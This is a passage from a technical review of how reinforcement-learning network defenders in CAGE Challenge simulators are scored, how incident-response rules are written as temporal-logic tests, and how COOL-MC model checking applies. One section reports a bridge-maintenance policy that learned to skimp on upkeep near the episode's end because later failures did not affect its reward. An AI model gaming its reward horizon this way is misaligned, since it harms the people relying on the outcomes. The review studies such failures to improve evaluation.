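Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review left out systems with several learning agents, such as the defenders in CAGE Challenge 4. The percentages therefore describe security research in general.

McFadden and colleagues also trained defenders on MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE Challenge 2, using four groups of settings with 20 agents in each. Changing a single setting changed the results a lot. After 2.5 million steps, the agents in two groups had stopped improving, while those in the other two were still getting better. A tree extracted from one of the improving agents would describe a policy that further training might change. The review recommends at least five training runs, and preferably 20 or 50 for stronger claims.

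### What the simulator adds to the score

Rice and colleagues' November 2026 audit shows that a defender's score can change a lot even when its behavior stays the same. They examined KEEP and H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender. These are the two CAGE Challenge 4 defenders with public code and trained networks, and most later work uses them for comparison.

The simulator discards any order that reaches a defender while the defender's previous action is still running, but the team still loses one point if the discarded order was a Restore. The reward tables in the challenge's instructions omit this penalty, and the observation described in those instructions doesn't show whether a defender is busy.

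KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because the code around their neural networks checks whether a defender is busy. Rice and colleagues switched off that check:

| | Score with the check | Score without it | Restores sent to busy defenders, per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −286.90 | 102.58 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136.43 | −282.41 | 145.98 |

For H-MARL, the loss more than doubled even though the simulator executed the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes and nothing on the network had changed.

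Because of the check, someone reading a log of executed actions could also wrongly conclude that the defender has learned to wait for one action to finish before ordering another. That behaviour comes from a few lines of ordinary code, so an extraction method that queries only the neural network would miss it. Anyone describing a defender needs to state whether "the policy" includes the code around the network.

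Even with the check on, KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode, and the penalty for them makes up 41.4% of its loss, compared with 27.3% of H-MARL's. The two defenders are 50.89 points apart, and the difference in their Restore penalties accounts for 40.3 of those points. The rest comes from everything else the reward counts, such as disrupted work and successful attacks. This breakdown does not explain why KEEP restores machines more often.

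Discarded orders can also mislead researchers about why a strategy fails. Rice and colleagues compared two hand-written defenders, one with decoys and one without, while a supervising rule sent extra Restores to both. Against Wrecker, the defender with decoys scored 243.6 points worse, which made decoys look more harmful than they were. Placing decoys kept that defender busy more of the time, so the simulator discarded more of its orders. When orders waited until the defender was free, the gap shrank to 40.7 points.

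### The true state and the available evidence

A Restore after a false alarm is a mistake given the true state but may be sensible given the alert. Conversely, an intruder could log in to a server without setting off an alert, and the defender could restore that server because of a random draw. This would remove the intruder, but the defender had no evidence to justify it. A reviewer who looks only at the true state would approve this Restore and reject the one after the false alarm, while a reviewer who looks only at the evidence would do the opposite.

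Rice and colleagues applied both standards to KEEP's Restores. By the true state, a Restore is correct if the attacker was on the machine just before the Restore finished, and 45.6% were. By the evidence, it is correct if the machine had raised an alert since the last time the defender cleaned it, and 71.6% were. The audit does not report how often the two standards agreed on an individual Restore, but the totals set limits:

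| Share of KEEP's Restores | Attacker on the machine | Machine clean |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on record | 17.2–45.6% | 26.0–54.4% |
| No alert on record | 0–28.4% | 0–28.4% |

At least a quarter of the Restores therefore wiped a clean machine that had an alert on record. The share that removed an intruder from a machine with no alert could be anywhere from zero to more than a quarter. The share with an alert on record may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers reconstructed it from observations that also contain traces of the defender's own last action.

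An alert on record is a low standard of evidence for a Restore. Alerts stay on record until the defender cleans the machine, so a defender that is slow to clean accumulates them, and almost any Restore it makes will then count as justified. In runs against the standard attacker, machines with an alert on record held an intruder 28.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% for all the machines the defenders could restore. There was also no alert on record for about half of the time that intruders spent on machines.

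A better standard would ask whether the evidence made an intrusion likely enough to act on. If p is the probability of an intruder given everything the defender has observed, L the loss that a Restore would prevent and c its cost, then a Restore is worthwhile when

p × L > c

With p = 0.285 and a penalty of one point, the Restore would have to prevent a loss of more than about 3.5 points to be worthwhile. A security team could replace the game's point values with its own, but p is hard to determine because it depends on the whole history of observations.

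Scoring against the true state is also easy to get wrong. Rice and colleagues first used the state recorded after each step, when a successful Restore had already removed the intruder. Every successful Restore therefore counted as a mistake, and KEEP's precision, the share of its Restores that were correct, was below 1%. The corrected figure uses the state three steps after the defender chose to restore the machine, so a Restore ordered on a clean machine counts as correct if the intruder arrived during those three steps.

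Published figures often omit the standard used to judge whether an action was correct. For example, Rice and colleagues found a table in another group's paper that lists a precision of 61% for KEEP with no definition of a correct action.

### A more precise defender with a worse score

Rice and colleagues also tested KEEP with a simple rule that uses the true state, which no real defender could see. If a defender's part of the network contains a machine with an intruder, the rule replaces KEEP's action with a Restore. Otherwise KEEP acts as usual. With the rule, 65.2% of the executed Restores were correct given the true state, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. The figure is below 100% because about a third of those Restores were KEEP's own.

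When the rule sent orders even while the defender was busy, it issued 401.8 per episode, of which about 74 ran. The combination scored 333 points worse than KEEP alone and did better in only one of 100 episodes. When the rule waited until the defender was free, it issued 74.3 orders per episode and the combination scored 5.5 points below KEEP alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Both versions executed the same actions in every episode, so the penalty for discarded orders explains the whole gap between their scores.

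The second version is the more useful comparison with KEEP. Excluding the Restore penalty, it scored 31.4 points better than KEEP, so the extra precision helped the network. But it also used Restore more often and lost 36.9 more points for doing so. Whether it is the better defender depends on whether one point is a reasonable penalty for restoring a machine.

### How the reward shapes conduct

The reward also determines what a policy learns. Bates and colleagues trained defenders on MiniCAGE with several rewards, including the standard CAGE reward and a sparse one that was zero on most kinds of step. The sparse reward gave one point for each step on which the attacker was confined to the user machines and had compromised none of them, presumably apart from the one it always holds.

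They needed a score that did not depend on either reward, so they counted compromised machines. They counted in the middle and at the end of each step and used the higher number, because a count at the end alone can miss an intrusion that the defender clears within the step. They trained 25 defenders with each reward and tested each defender for 1,000 episodes.

| | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
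|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines per step, average | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Compromised machines per step, worst 5% of results | 2.02 | 3.11 |
| Attacker gains root in the operational group, per episode | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Attacker gains root among the company servers, per episode | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Successful Impacts on the operational server, per episode | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The defenders' average scores are close, but they behave very differently. Those trained with the standard reward repeatedly let the attacker gain root on important machines, and presumably removed the attacker before it could do much harm. Those trained with the sparse reward mostly kept the attacker confined to the user machines. They also used Restore less, although their reward did not penalise its use.

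Bates and colleagues consider the sparse reward's policy much better aligned with the goals of network security. That seems right if the main aim is to keep intruders away from important machines. But under this policy, Impact succeeded about nine times as often and the worst results were worse. A team whose first priority is to keep the operational server working might choose the other policy.

In a simpler simulator, with up to 50 machines in a chain, the sparse reward gave better average and worst results. When the attacker moved first on the 50-machine network, all 25 training runs with the sparse reward found the best possible policy, and none of the runs with detailed penalties did. But the policies were sensitive to the order of moves. When that order was random, the average number of compromised machines under the sparse reward rose from 0.9 to about 27. Bates and colleagues add that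 sparse rewards work well here partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, which is not true of every safety-critical task.

### What to measure besides reward

Hicks and colleagues describe a November 2025 workshop where specialists recommended measuring what happens on the network as well as the reward. For the attacker, these measurements include how often it strikes, which machines it attacks and what kind of attack it uses. For the defender, the specialists suggested recording where in the network it acts most and how often it takes each type of action. They also recommended doing several independent training runs with different random seeds, reporting confidence intervals, and checking whether the results depend on the order in which the attacker and defender move.

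Rice and colleagues' advice on reporting covers much of the information missing from these measurements. A published score should come with the exact version of the trained network and code, the method of choosing actions, the attacker, and the standard used for any claim that an action was correct. It should also be clear whether action counts refer to orders or to executed actions. These details would also make a fidelity figure easier to interpret, as would a description of the situations in which the analyst compared the copy with the policy.

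The workshop's measurements do not assess whether the defender had good reason for an action at the time. To judge that, an analyst needs both the defender's observations up to that point and the true state. The evaluation script for CAGE Challenge 4 saves the observations and executed actions but not the true state, so the analyst would have to modify the script before running any episodes.

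## The rules security teams work by, and how to write them as tests

Whether a defender had good reason to restore a machine depends on the evidence it had and on what its organisation allows. Security teams take their rules from several kinds of document, some much more precise than others.

### From national guidance to standing orders

The most general rules come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance is voluntary for organisations outside the federal government. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of NIST's incident response guidance (SP 800-61 Revision 3) and replaced a 2012 incident-handling handbook. It leaves out the handbook's practical detail because methods now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one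 document to cover.

Most of the new edition is a long table of desired outcomes, such as "Incidents are contained". To check a trace against that outcome, someone would first have to decide what counts as contained and how quickly it has to happen. For evidence handling, Nelson and colleagues refer readers to their own organisation's procedures, and add that teams might not follow formal rules in every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. A few of their recommendations are specific enough to test, such as checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them.

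The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives civilian federal agencies more detailed instructions in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which includes a checklist with columns for the action taken and the date completed. An agency must notify CISA within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred. Before starting eradication, the stage in which it deletes malicious code and rebuilds machines, the agency should make sure it has collected all the evidence. If a machine needs forensic analysis, the team should copy its memory and disk. CISA built this playbook on the 2012 handbook, but Nelson and colleagues still recommend it as an example.

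The playbook covers only confirmed malicious activity that is or might still turn out to be a major incident. Common malware on a single machine normally falls outside it, so a defender that wipes one infected laptop without copying the disk has not necessarily broken the rule on evidence.

The checklist's numbering also doesn't reliably show the order of steps. Item 9a is to return systems to operational use, but the thorough testing required before they go back online is item 9g, and item 9l repeats 9a. The one-hour notice is item 11a, after the post-incident review. A program that required the steps in numbered order would reject correct responses.

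*CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0*, published by the standards body OASIS in November 2023, defines a playbook format that software can read directly. A CACAO playbook is a structured file that lists the steps of a workflow, the commands for each step, and the people or systems that carry them out. The format removes much of the guesswork about the order of steps, but a valid file can still contain bad instructions, such as wiping a machine before anyone copies its disk. OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organisation can use them, and some authors deliberately keep theirs abstract. Each version of a playbook has an identifier and a modification time, which an analyst should record with the result of any compliance check.

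The most specific layer is an organisation's own approvals and standing orders. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an incident-response policy list which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. Senior leaders may reserve some decisions for themselves, such as rebuilding a critical service. These rules are often easy to test because they name an action and a person, but outside researchers will rarely have access to them.

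A standing order such as "restore user machines at any time, but servers only on request" is in effect an approval given in advance. Such orders matter especially for a learned defender, which may act faster than anyone can approve its actions. In a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Lohn and colleagues envisage defenders that make high-stakes decisions without asking first, but only within authorised bounds. They recommend that policymakers set targets for an agent's capability and trustworthiness based on the risk of the decisions it may make.

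| Source | Requirement | What a test still needs |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Contain incidents | A meaning for "contain" and a deadline |
| NIST | Check backups before restoring from them | A record of both events |
| CISA | Give notice within one hour | The times of the determination and the notice |
| CISA | Allow adequate time to confirm that systems are clear | A length of time |
| Standing order (invented) | Get the duty manager's approval before shutting down the payroll server | A record of the approval |

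### How playbooks fare in use

A precise rule can still be a bad one. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) found that almost no one had measured whether playbooks work, although 140 of 200 security staff in one survey used them. They ran two small studies with a network operations centre and a software developer, both new to playbooks.

In the first study, 12 employees each wrote two playbooks, one for a password-guessing attack and one for the misuse of a valid password. They followed NIST's 2012 handbook for one playbook and IACD, a government-backed method that produces flowcharts, for the other. A playbook took 42 minutes on average with the handbook and 33 with IACD. Three outside experts shared the reviewing and judged that 11 of the 24 playbooks were not detailed enough for real use.

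Many playbooks left out steps the response depended on, such as checking whether an alert was genuine. Most left out at least some information about whom to contact. Four relied too heavily on automation. Several playbooks disabled accounts automatically during a password-guessing attack, which could lock out the administrators who had to respond. The experts thought one playbook might hinder a response, partly because its steps were in the wrong order.

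For the second study, the network centre adopted two of the highest-rated playbooks. A trusted employee then staged three attacks without warning. Stevens and colleagues counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes.

| Exercise | Attack | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Password guessing | Two people noticed it after 10 and 12 minutes, and finished within an hour of noticing | One person overlooked the alert at least 19 times and reported the attack after 335 hours |
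| January 2020 | Misuse of a valid password | One person finished in 65 minutes | The same junior had not noticed after 11 days |
| March 2020, with revised playbooks | Misuse of a valid password | None took part | The same junior and a new employee finished in 90 and 104 minutes |

The revised playbooks had exact commands, clearer titles and lists of whom to inform. However, the centre had also walked its staff through both scenarios and encouraged juniors to ask senior colleagues for help, and one of the two juniors had already faced the same kind of attack once. The improvement is large, but the study can't show how much of it came from the playbooks. The whole second study had only five participants.

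The experienced staff succeeded in the first two exercises but gave most of the credit to their own experience, and one complained that "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". A test that counted every departure from the playbook as an error might therefore have marked down the best responders. The junior failed earlier, by not recognising the alert as the event that should start the playbook, so the quality of the later steps hardly mattered.

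There is still little research on this question. *Do You Play It by the Books?* (Schlette, Empl et al., 2024) has since studied playbooks and the factors that influence them. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that analysts often depart from documented steps in systematic ways, but it studies language-model assistants and did not test a reinforcement-learning policy.

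A playbook seems more useful as a source of individual rules than as a complete script for correct behaviour. A team could pick out the few requirements it would enforce on its own staff, such as getting approval before shutting down a server, and let the learned defender choose its other actions freely. If the defender breaks one of these rules, that is a reason for someone to review the incident, but the rule itself may be wrong.

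### From a sentence to a formula

Take the requirement to act quickly when a server shows signs of a break-in. CISA calls containment a high priority but sets no deadline. An analyst could turn it into a test for the CAGE 2 defender as follows:

1. **Choose the rule.** The analyst picks a single requirement and records which document and version it comes from. Here it is containment of a compromised server.
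2. **Define the trigger.** The rule applies whenever the defender's observation shows a break-in alert on a server. The true state would be a different trigger, and would hold the defender responsible for intrusions it could not see.
3. **Map the words to observations and actions.** To contain an incident is to stop it from spreading. CAGE 2 has no action that disconnects a machine, so the closest match is to clear the attacker off it with Remove or Restore.
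4. **Set the time window and the exceptions.** Suppose the team allows three further steps and no exceptions. The game counts steps, not minutes, so a deadline in minutes would need a conversion that somebody has to choose.
5. **Write the formula.** The formula must be true or false of any recorded trace, without further interpretation.

Temporal logic is a standard notation for the last step. It adds symbols for time to the ordinary symbols for "and", "or" and "not". Here, each step of a trace is an observation followed by the defender's action.

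| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ¬A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B are both true |
| A ∨ B | At least one of A and B is true |
| A → B | If A is true, so is B |
| □A | A is true at this step and every later one ("always") |
| ◇A | A is true at this step or some later one ("eventually") |
| ◇≤k A | A is true at this step or within the next k steps |
| O A | A is true at this step or was true at some earlier one ("once") |
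| O≤k A | A is true at this step or was true within the last k steps |
| A S B | B is or was true at some step, and A has been true at every step after it ("since") |

The containment rule, for every server s, becomes

□(alert(s) → ◇≤3 (remove(s) ∨ restore(s)))

If there is a break-in alert on the server at any step, the defender must use Remove or Restore on the server at that step or within the next three. If an alert first appears on the second-last step of an episode and the defender has not acted by the end, the analyst should count the case as undecided, because the defender still had time to comply.

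This is a required-step rule, one of three kinds that Barbieri and colleagues also use to check plans written by language models. Their version requires containment when the records show a reverse shell, in which a compromised machine opens a command line for the attacker. They kept the trigger narrow so that an administrator's ambiguous command would not count as a missed containment, but this meant the rule matched none of their 200 incidents. A compliance figure therefore means little without the number of times the rule applied.

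The second kind of rule fixes an order. "Collect evidence before restoring a machine" could be written, for every machine m, as

□(restore(m) → O collect(m))

This has a loophole. If the defender collected evidence from a machine at step 5, it could restore that machine at step 80 after a completely different intrusion and still pass. The "since" symbol closes it:

□(restore(m) → (¬new_break-in(m) S collect(m)))

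Now the defender must have collected evidence from the machine, with no new break-in there afterwards.

An approval rule looks similar:

□(isolate(m) → O≤10 approved(isolate, m))

Here the approval has to name both the action and the machine, and it expires after ten steps. This rule differs from one about the order of steps because the defender doesn't control the earlier event. A defender can always collect evidence if it has an action for it, but only another party can approve an isolation. The trace must therefore record the approver's answer as well as the defender's request, since the request may have been refused.

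### Three rules for the CAGE 2 defender

**"Use the least disruptive action that suffices."** Nelson and colleagues come close to this when they recommend weighing precision in recovery, for instance by restoring only the affected files instead of all of them. In CAGE 2, the rule means using Remove against an attacker with limited access and saving Restore for one with root. Judged by the true state, it is

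□(restore(m) → root(m))

where root(m) means that the attacker has root on the machine when the defender acts. Claypoole and colleagues' figures for the two competition defenders imply that at least 65–70% of their Restores broke this version of the rule.

Two other versions judge the defender only by what it had observed:

- Strict: □(restore(m) → seen_root(m))
- Lenient: □(restore(m) → (alert(m) ∧ ¬seen_limited(m)))

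Here seen_root and seen_limited refer to the latest evidence about the attacker's access, such as the result of an Analyse action, and alert(m) means that there is an unresolved sign of a break-in. The strict version allows a Restore only on evidence of root. The lenient version also allows it when the defender knows of a break-in but not how far it has gone. Four invented Restores show how the verdicts differ:

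| Attacker's true access | Defender's evidence | True state | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Analyse showed limited access | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Limited | Alert only | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| Root | Alert only | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Root | Analyse showed limited access one step earlier | Kept | Broken | Broken |

The last row can happen because the attacker may escalate just after the defender has analysed the machine.

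The lenient version is probably the fairest test of judgement, since it counts a Restore as a violation only when the machine had no alert or the defender's evidence favoured Remove. But a defender that never uses Analyse could still do well on it, because it would seldom have evidence of limited access. An analyst can prevent this by adding a rule about the order of actions that CAGE 2 does support, such as □(restore(m) → O≤3 analyse(m)). This rule also has a drawback, since every Analyse gives the attacker another move.

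An analyst cannot test the rule **"Preserve evidence before restoring"** in CAGE 2 because none of the available actions preserves evidence. If the analyst applies the formula anyway, collect(m) is false at every step, so every Restore is a breach and only defenders that never restore anything pass. The result would look like a serious finding about the policy, but it follows entirely from the list of actions.

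Analyse gives the defender information about a machine, but it doesn't count as collecting evidence because it doesn't save a copy of the disk or memory for an investigator to use later. A test built on it would show whether the defender examines machines before restoring them, which is useful to know as long as the analyst describes the result that way.

**"Obtain approval before isolating a production machine."** This rule fails in the opposite way, because every trace satisfies it. CAGE 2 has no isolation action, so isolate(m) is always false, and an "if … then" formula is true whenever its first part is false. The defender would score 100% for compliance even though the simulator has no approver.

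If the analyst replaces isolation with Restore, the most disruptive action in the game, the result reverses. The game still has nobody to approve actions, so every Restore breaks the rule.

To test the last two rules, researchers would have to extend the simulator and retrain the defender. For evidence collection, the simulator would need an action that takes time, and a record of whether the evidence from the current intrusion still exists. For approval, it would need a simulated approver that is sometimes slow and sometimes refuses. If the approver always agreed at once, the test could show that the defender requests approval, but not that it waits for an answer or complies with a refusal.

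A team can already use CAGE 2 to test a standing order that depends only on the machine and the action. For example, "Never restore the operational server" is written as □¬restore(operational server). That order may not be sensible, because the defender could then never dislodge an attacker who has root on that server.

### Rules that conflict

Rules that are reasonable separately may be impossible to follow together. Suppose a team requires containment within three steps of an alert and also requires approval for every containment action. If the approver takes five steps to answer, no defender can comply with both rules. An analyst who checks the rules one at a time will find a violation in every such incident and may blame the learned policy.

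Two of SOCpilot's rules could conflict in this way. One requires containment after a reverse shell, and the other forbids isolating a machine without approval. Barbieri and colleagues' checking program repairs a plan in a fixed order, adding missing steps and later deleting actions that lack approval. It would presumably add the isolation and then delete it, giving approval priority over containment. Barbieri and colleagues also describe a setting that refers the action to a person instead. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but the head of a security team would want to know which one the program makes.

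Rewriting the rules is usually better than leaving the outcome to a program's sequence. In the example above, the team could require the defender to contain the intrusion or ask for approval within three steps:

□(alert(s) → ◇≤3 (contain(s) ∨ request(contain, s)))

Some rules conflict over more than deadlines. Nelson and colleagues point out that watching an attacker can yield evidence but delays containment, and the attacker may reach other systems in the meantime. They advise teams to consult their legal department before trying it. CISA also warns against containment that alerts the attacker before the team knows the full extent of the intrusion. Someone has to decide how much risk the organisation should accept for better evidence before that decision can be written as a formula.

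### Words that need judgement

Many phrases in CISA's playbook give responders room to decide. Teams should choose an "appropriate" containment strategy, make sure they have contained the attacker "sufficiently", and preserve evidence "as necessary". This flexibility is useful to an experienced responder, but these terms must be defined before a program can apply the rules.

The security team can sometimes replace a vague phrase with a testable condition. For example, "as necessary" might become "whenever the machine is a server or holds personal data". Where people disagree about a number, the analyst can test several. The two competition defenders generally cleared an intrusion within one or two steps, so they would usually pass with a limit of two steps but might often fail with a limit of one. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

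Other phrases are hard to write as tests. CISA's checklist tells teams to choose a containment strategy based on the need for evidence, service availability, resource limits, and how long the measures will last. Any fixed formula for an "appropriate" strategy would have to weight these factors for every incident. It would probably be more honest to give experienced reviewers a sample of incidents and report how often they agree. Stevens and colleagues similarly had two experts rate 10 of the 24 playbooks, and needed a third to settle a disagreement only once.

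### Who decides the mapping

Every translated rule contains choices that its source does not settle. In the containment example, the analyst chose what counts as a sign of a break-in, which actions count as containment, and how many steps the defender has. If the people who built the defender make these choices alone, they can easily pick a version that the defender passes, even without meaning to.

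*Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (Huff, Dale and colleagues, 2026) used a language model for a similar job. To train a policy that chooses security improvements within a budget, Huff and colleagues needed to link 42 practices from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to a catalogue of 95 defensive measures. The model scored from 1 to 5 how directly each practice supports each measure, and gave a short reason. This is a practical way to handle nearly 4,000 pairs. But they left out practices that mainly concern governance and incident response, the ones that matter most here, and their scores estimate how well an organisation can carry out a measure. Mistakes are more serious in a compliance rule, because they could let a defender that destroys evidence pass the check, while a mistaken score would make a plan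 somewhat worse.

Barbieri and colleagues left decisions about the rules to people. When an audit of their incidents suggested that isolating a machine should need approval, they added that rule only after manual review. They also published their list of actions, their rules, and the table that maps analysts' recorded tasks to those actions, so anyone who disagrees with a choice can change it and rerun the check.

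Whoever has authority over a rule should approve its formula, with help from someone who knows exactly what each action does in the simulator. Few heads of security read temporal logic, so it would help to show them short traces, such as the four Restores above, and ask which ones break the rule. If their answers differ from the formula's results, the formula needs to change before anyone uses it to check the learned defender.

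## Computing whether a policy keeps a rule

An analyst can check a formula against one trace at a time, but a policy can produce an enormous number of traces because exploits fail at random, false alarms appear, and the policy itself may choose actions at random. A security team therefore needs to know how likely the policy is to break a rule. Probabilistic model checking computes that probability exactly if the analyst has a complete model of the environment.

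### From a policy to a Markov chain

The model is a Markov decision process. On its own it does not determine how likely a breach is, because that depends on which actions the defender takes. Once the policy chooses in every state it can reach, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

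where the sum runs over all actions a.

Take the rule that a defender must analyse a server before restoring it, and an invented policy. After an alert, the policy restores the server at once with probability 0.1, which is a breach. With probability 0.6 it analyses the server, which complies with the rule and ends the case. With probability 0.3 it waits, and the alert recurs at the next step. Let x be the probability of an eventual breach. Either the breach happens now, or the defender waits and faces the same situation again:

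x = 0.1 + 0.3x, so x = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.143

The policy breaks the rule in about 14% of cases, although it restores the server immediately only 10% of the time. If an episode contains five separate cases, the probability of at least one breach is 1 − (6/7)⁵, or about 54%. A larger chain has one equation like this for each state, and the model checker solves them together.

Analysts write their queries in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). It combines the "eventually" symbol ◇ with U, for "until", and puts a probability in front:

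| Query | Meaning | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P=?(◇ breach) | How likely is a breach at any time? | 0.143 |
| P=?(◇≤2 breach) | How likely is a breach within two steps? | 0.13 |
| P≤0.05(◇ breach) | Is the probability of a breach at most 5%? | No |
| P=?(alert U closed) | How likely is the alert to continue until the case closes properly? | 0.857 |

These operators describe future states, but rules about evidence and approval depend on what has already happened. The usual solution is to add a fact to the state, such as whether the defender has analysed the server since the last break-in. If the defender chooses Restore while that fact is false, the next state is labelled "breach", so the first query in the table can be used to check the rule.

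### The COOL-MC tool

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool that builds the Markov chain directly from a trained neural network. The tool starts at the initial state, queries the network for an action, and adds only the states that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until none remain, then passes the chain to Storm, an established model checker. The tool needs only the network's outputs, so it works with any number of layers. Its results apply to the network itself, unlike the proofs about VIPER's trees.

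Leaving out actions the policy never takes saves a lot of memory. In one test, an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a 10-by-10 grid. The full model had about 1.1 million states and 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain for a trained policy had a million states but only 29 million transitions. The tool took 52 minutes to build it, and Storm checked it in under four minutes. On a 12-by-12 grid, the chain had three million states, and the check failed.

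The 2022 version always took the policy's most likely action. In the example above that action is Analyse, so the tool would have reported no breaches. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, fixed this by including every action with a probability above zero. In Crazy Climber, a game in which the player climbs a wall while objects fall, the probability of an eventual collision was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 for the policy as trained. The 1 may be partly due to the query having no time limit, since even a small risk becomes a certainty if it recurs forever. For a defender that works in episodes of 100 steps, ◇≤100 would be a better query.

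The more accurate check also took longer. The Crazy Climber chain grew from 8,192 to 40,960 states, and the total time rose from about two and a half minutes to 22 minutes. The faster check is of little use for a defender like KEEP, which people usually run with random draws.

### Sepsis, bridges and platelets

Gross published three applications of the tool in 2026, none of them in security. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) used a public model of intensive care for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Other researchers had built the model from about 17,000 patient records. It has 717 states and 25 actions. Each action combines one of five dose levels of intravenous fluid with one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure.

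This model is small enough to check in full, without choosing a policy. The probability of survival ranges from 63.3% under the worst policy to 87.5% under the best. Under any policy, at least 52.7% of patients reach a state with low blood pressure. Limits like these would be valuable for operational rules. If even the best possible policy misses a containment deadline in a fifth of incidents, retraining can't bring the rate below that.

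Gross then trained a policy to copy the best one, and refined it while a filter replaced every suboptimal action. It reached the maximum survival rate, as expected after that training. Its chain still had 717 states, but the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. PCTL queries showed that 21.6% of patients survived without the policy ever treating them, and that just over half received the maximum dose of fluid alone at some point.

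Removing one input at a time and recomputing survival showed that the policy depended mainly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A second method ranked that input first in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy adjusts the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Alternatively, the policy may use the dose to tell the model's 716 patient conditions apart. In either case, it could fail on patients whose dose and condition are less closely linked, and the survival rate alone would not have revealed this.

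In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges for 20 years on a shared budget. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, while the chain for the query about bridge failure has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. With the trained policy, the probability that a bridge fails is 3.55%, but a perfect policy could reduce it to zero in the full model.

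Gross also altered the policy's input so that the year always fell in the last four-year budget period, while the true year advanced normally. This raised the failure probability to 7.5%. The policy had apparently learned to do too little maintenance near the end, because a collapse after year 20 would not affect its reward. A network defender trained in episodes of fixed length could learn to do the same if its input shows how much time is left, as the mission phase partly does in CAGE Challenge 4.

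The third study, *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), checked a policy that orders platelets, a blood product that expires within about five days. The probability of running out within 200 steps was 2.9%. The study also queried the expected number of steps before an event. A security team could use this kind of query to find how soon, on average, a defender first shuts down a server.

The bridge figures are based on invented deterioration rates, and the sepsis model's developers warn against using it to guide treatment. Only the method carries over to network defence, where the main difficulty is getting a model.

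### Fitting a computer network into a model

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the running case. Its defence agent can make only the moves allowed by a learned graph of causes and effects. Within each phase of an investigation, the agent cannot return to an earlier state, which makes checking easier. The paper explains how temporal formulas and PCTL queries could limit the agent's behaviour. It also stresses that any guarantee depends on the learned graph being correct and covers the model, not the whole physical network.

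*On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) checked an agent that had to reach a goal despite an opponent that was also learning. The states in the paper's Markov chain were the agent's locations, so the opponent affected only the probabilities of moving between them, and a new opponent would require a new chain.

A model of CAGE Challenge 2 could be too large to check. If the attacker can have no access, limited access or root access on each of the 12 exposed machines, there are 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. Recording whether the defender has collected evidence from each machine multiplies this by 2¹², to about 2.2 billion. The model would also need to track the decoys, the alerts and the attacker's progress through its script. A tool that explores only reachable states would skip the many combinations that can never occur. Still, the largest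 chain that Storm could check in the 2022 tests had 1.8 million states.

Leaving details out of the model is difficult because the policy needs all its inputs to choose an action. If the model omits an input, Gross and colleagues' tool includes every action that the policy would take for at least one value of that input. Storm then computes the lowest and highest possible probability of a breach. The true probability lies between them, but the range may be too wide to be useful if the omitted input matters a great deal.

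Partial observability adds to the problem because COOL-MC computes the observation from the model's state, so the state of a CAGE 2 model would have to include every false alarm. The tool also requires a policy without memory, though an analyst can sometimes meet this requirement by adding the policy's memory to the model's state. For the hierarchical defender that picks a subagent at the fourth step, the state would have to record which subagent is active and what led to the choice. This is much harder for a recurrent network, because its memory is a list of numbers that can take a vast number of values.

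The model may also be wrong. Gross and colleagues' tool lets users train a policy in one environment and check it in a separately written model, but it does not verify that the two match. If a model of CAGE Challenge 4 ignored how the simulator treats orders to busy defenders, the result would be exact for the model but could be wrong for the simulator. An analyst can run the same actions in both and compare the results, but agreement does not show that either resembles the organisation's network. The policy's action probabilities come directly from the neural network, but the chance that an exploit succeeds or a user triggers a false alarm has to be estimated from data, and the computed breach rate is only as accurate as those estimates.

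### Sampling when there is no model

Without a model, the analyst can run the policy in the simulator and count breaches. The calculation used earlier for events that never occurred in 1,000 episodes also gives the number of episodes needed. To rule out a breach rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, the probability of n independent episodes without a breach must be at most 5% at that rate:

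0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 episodes without a breach are therefore enough. If one breach occurs, the analyst needs about 4,750 episodes to support the same claim. The analyst should choose the number of episodes in advance instead of adding more until the result looks good.

The rule also has to apply in the episodes counted. If a server raises an alert in only a tenth of episodes, about 300 of 3,000 episodes are relevant. If the defender never breaks the rule in those 300, the analyst can conclude only that it does so in fewer than about 1% of the episodes where the rule applies.

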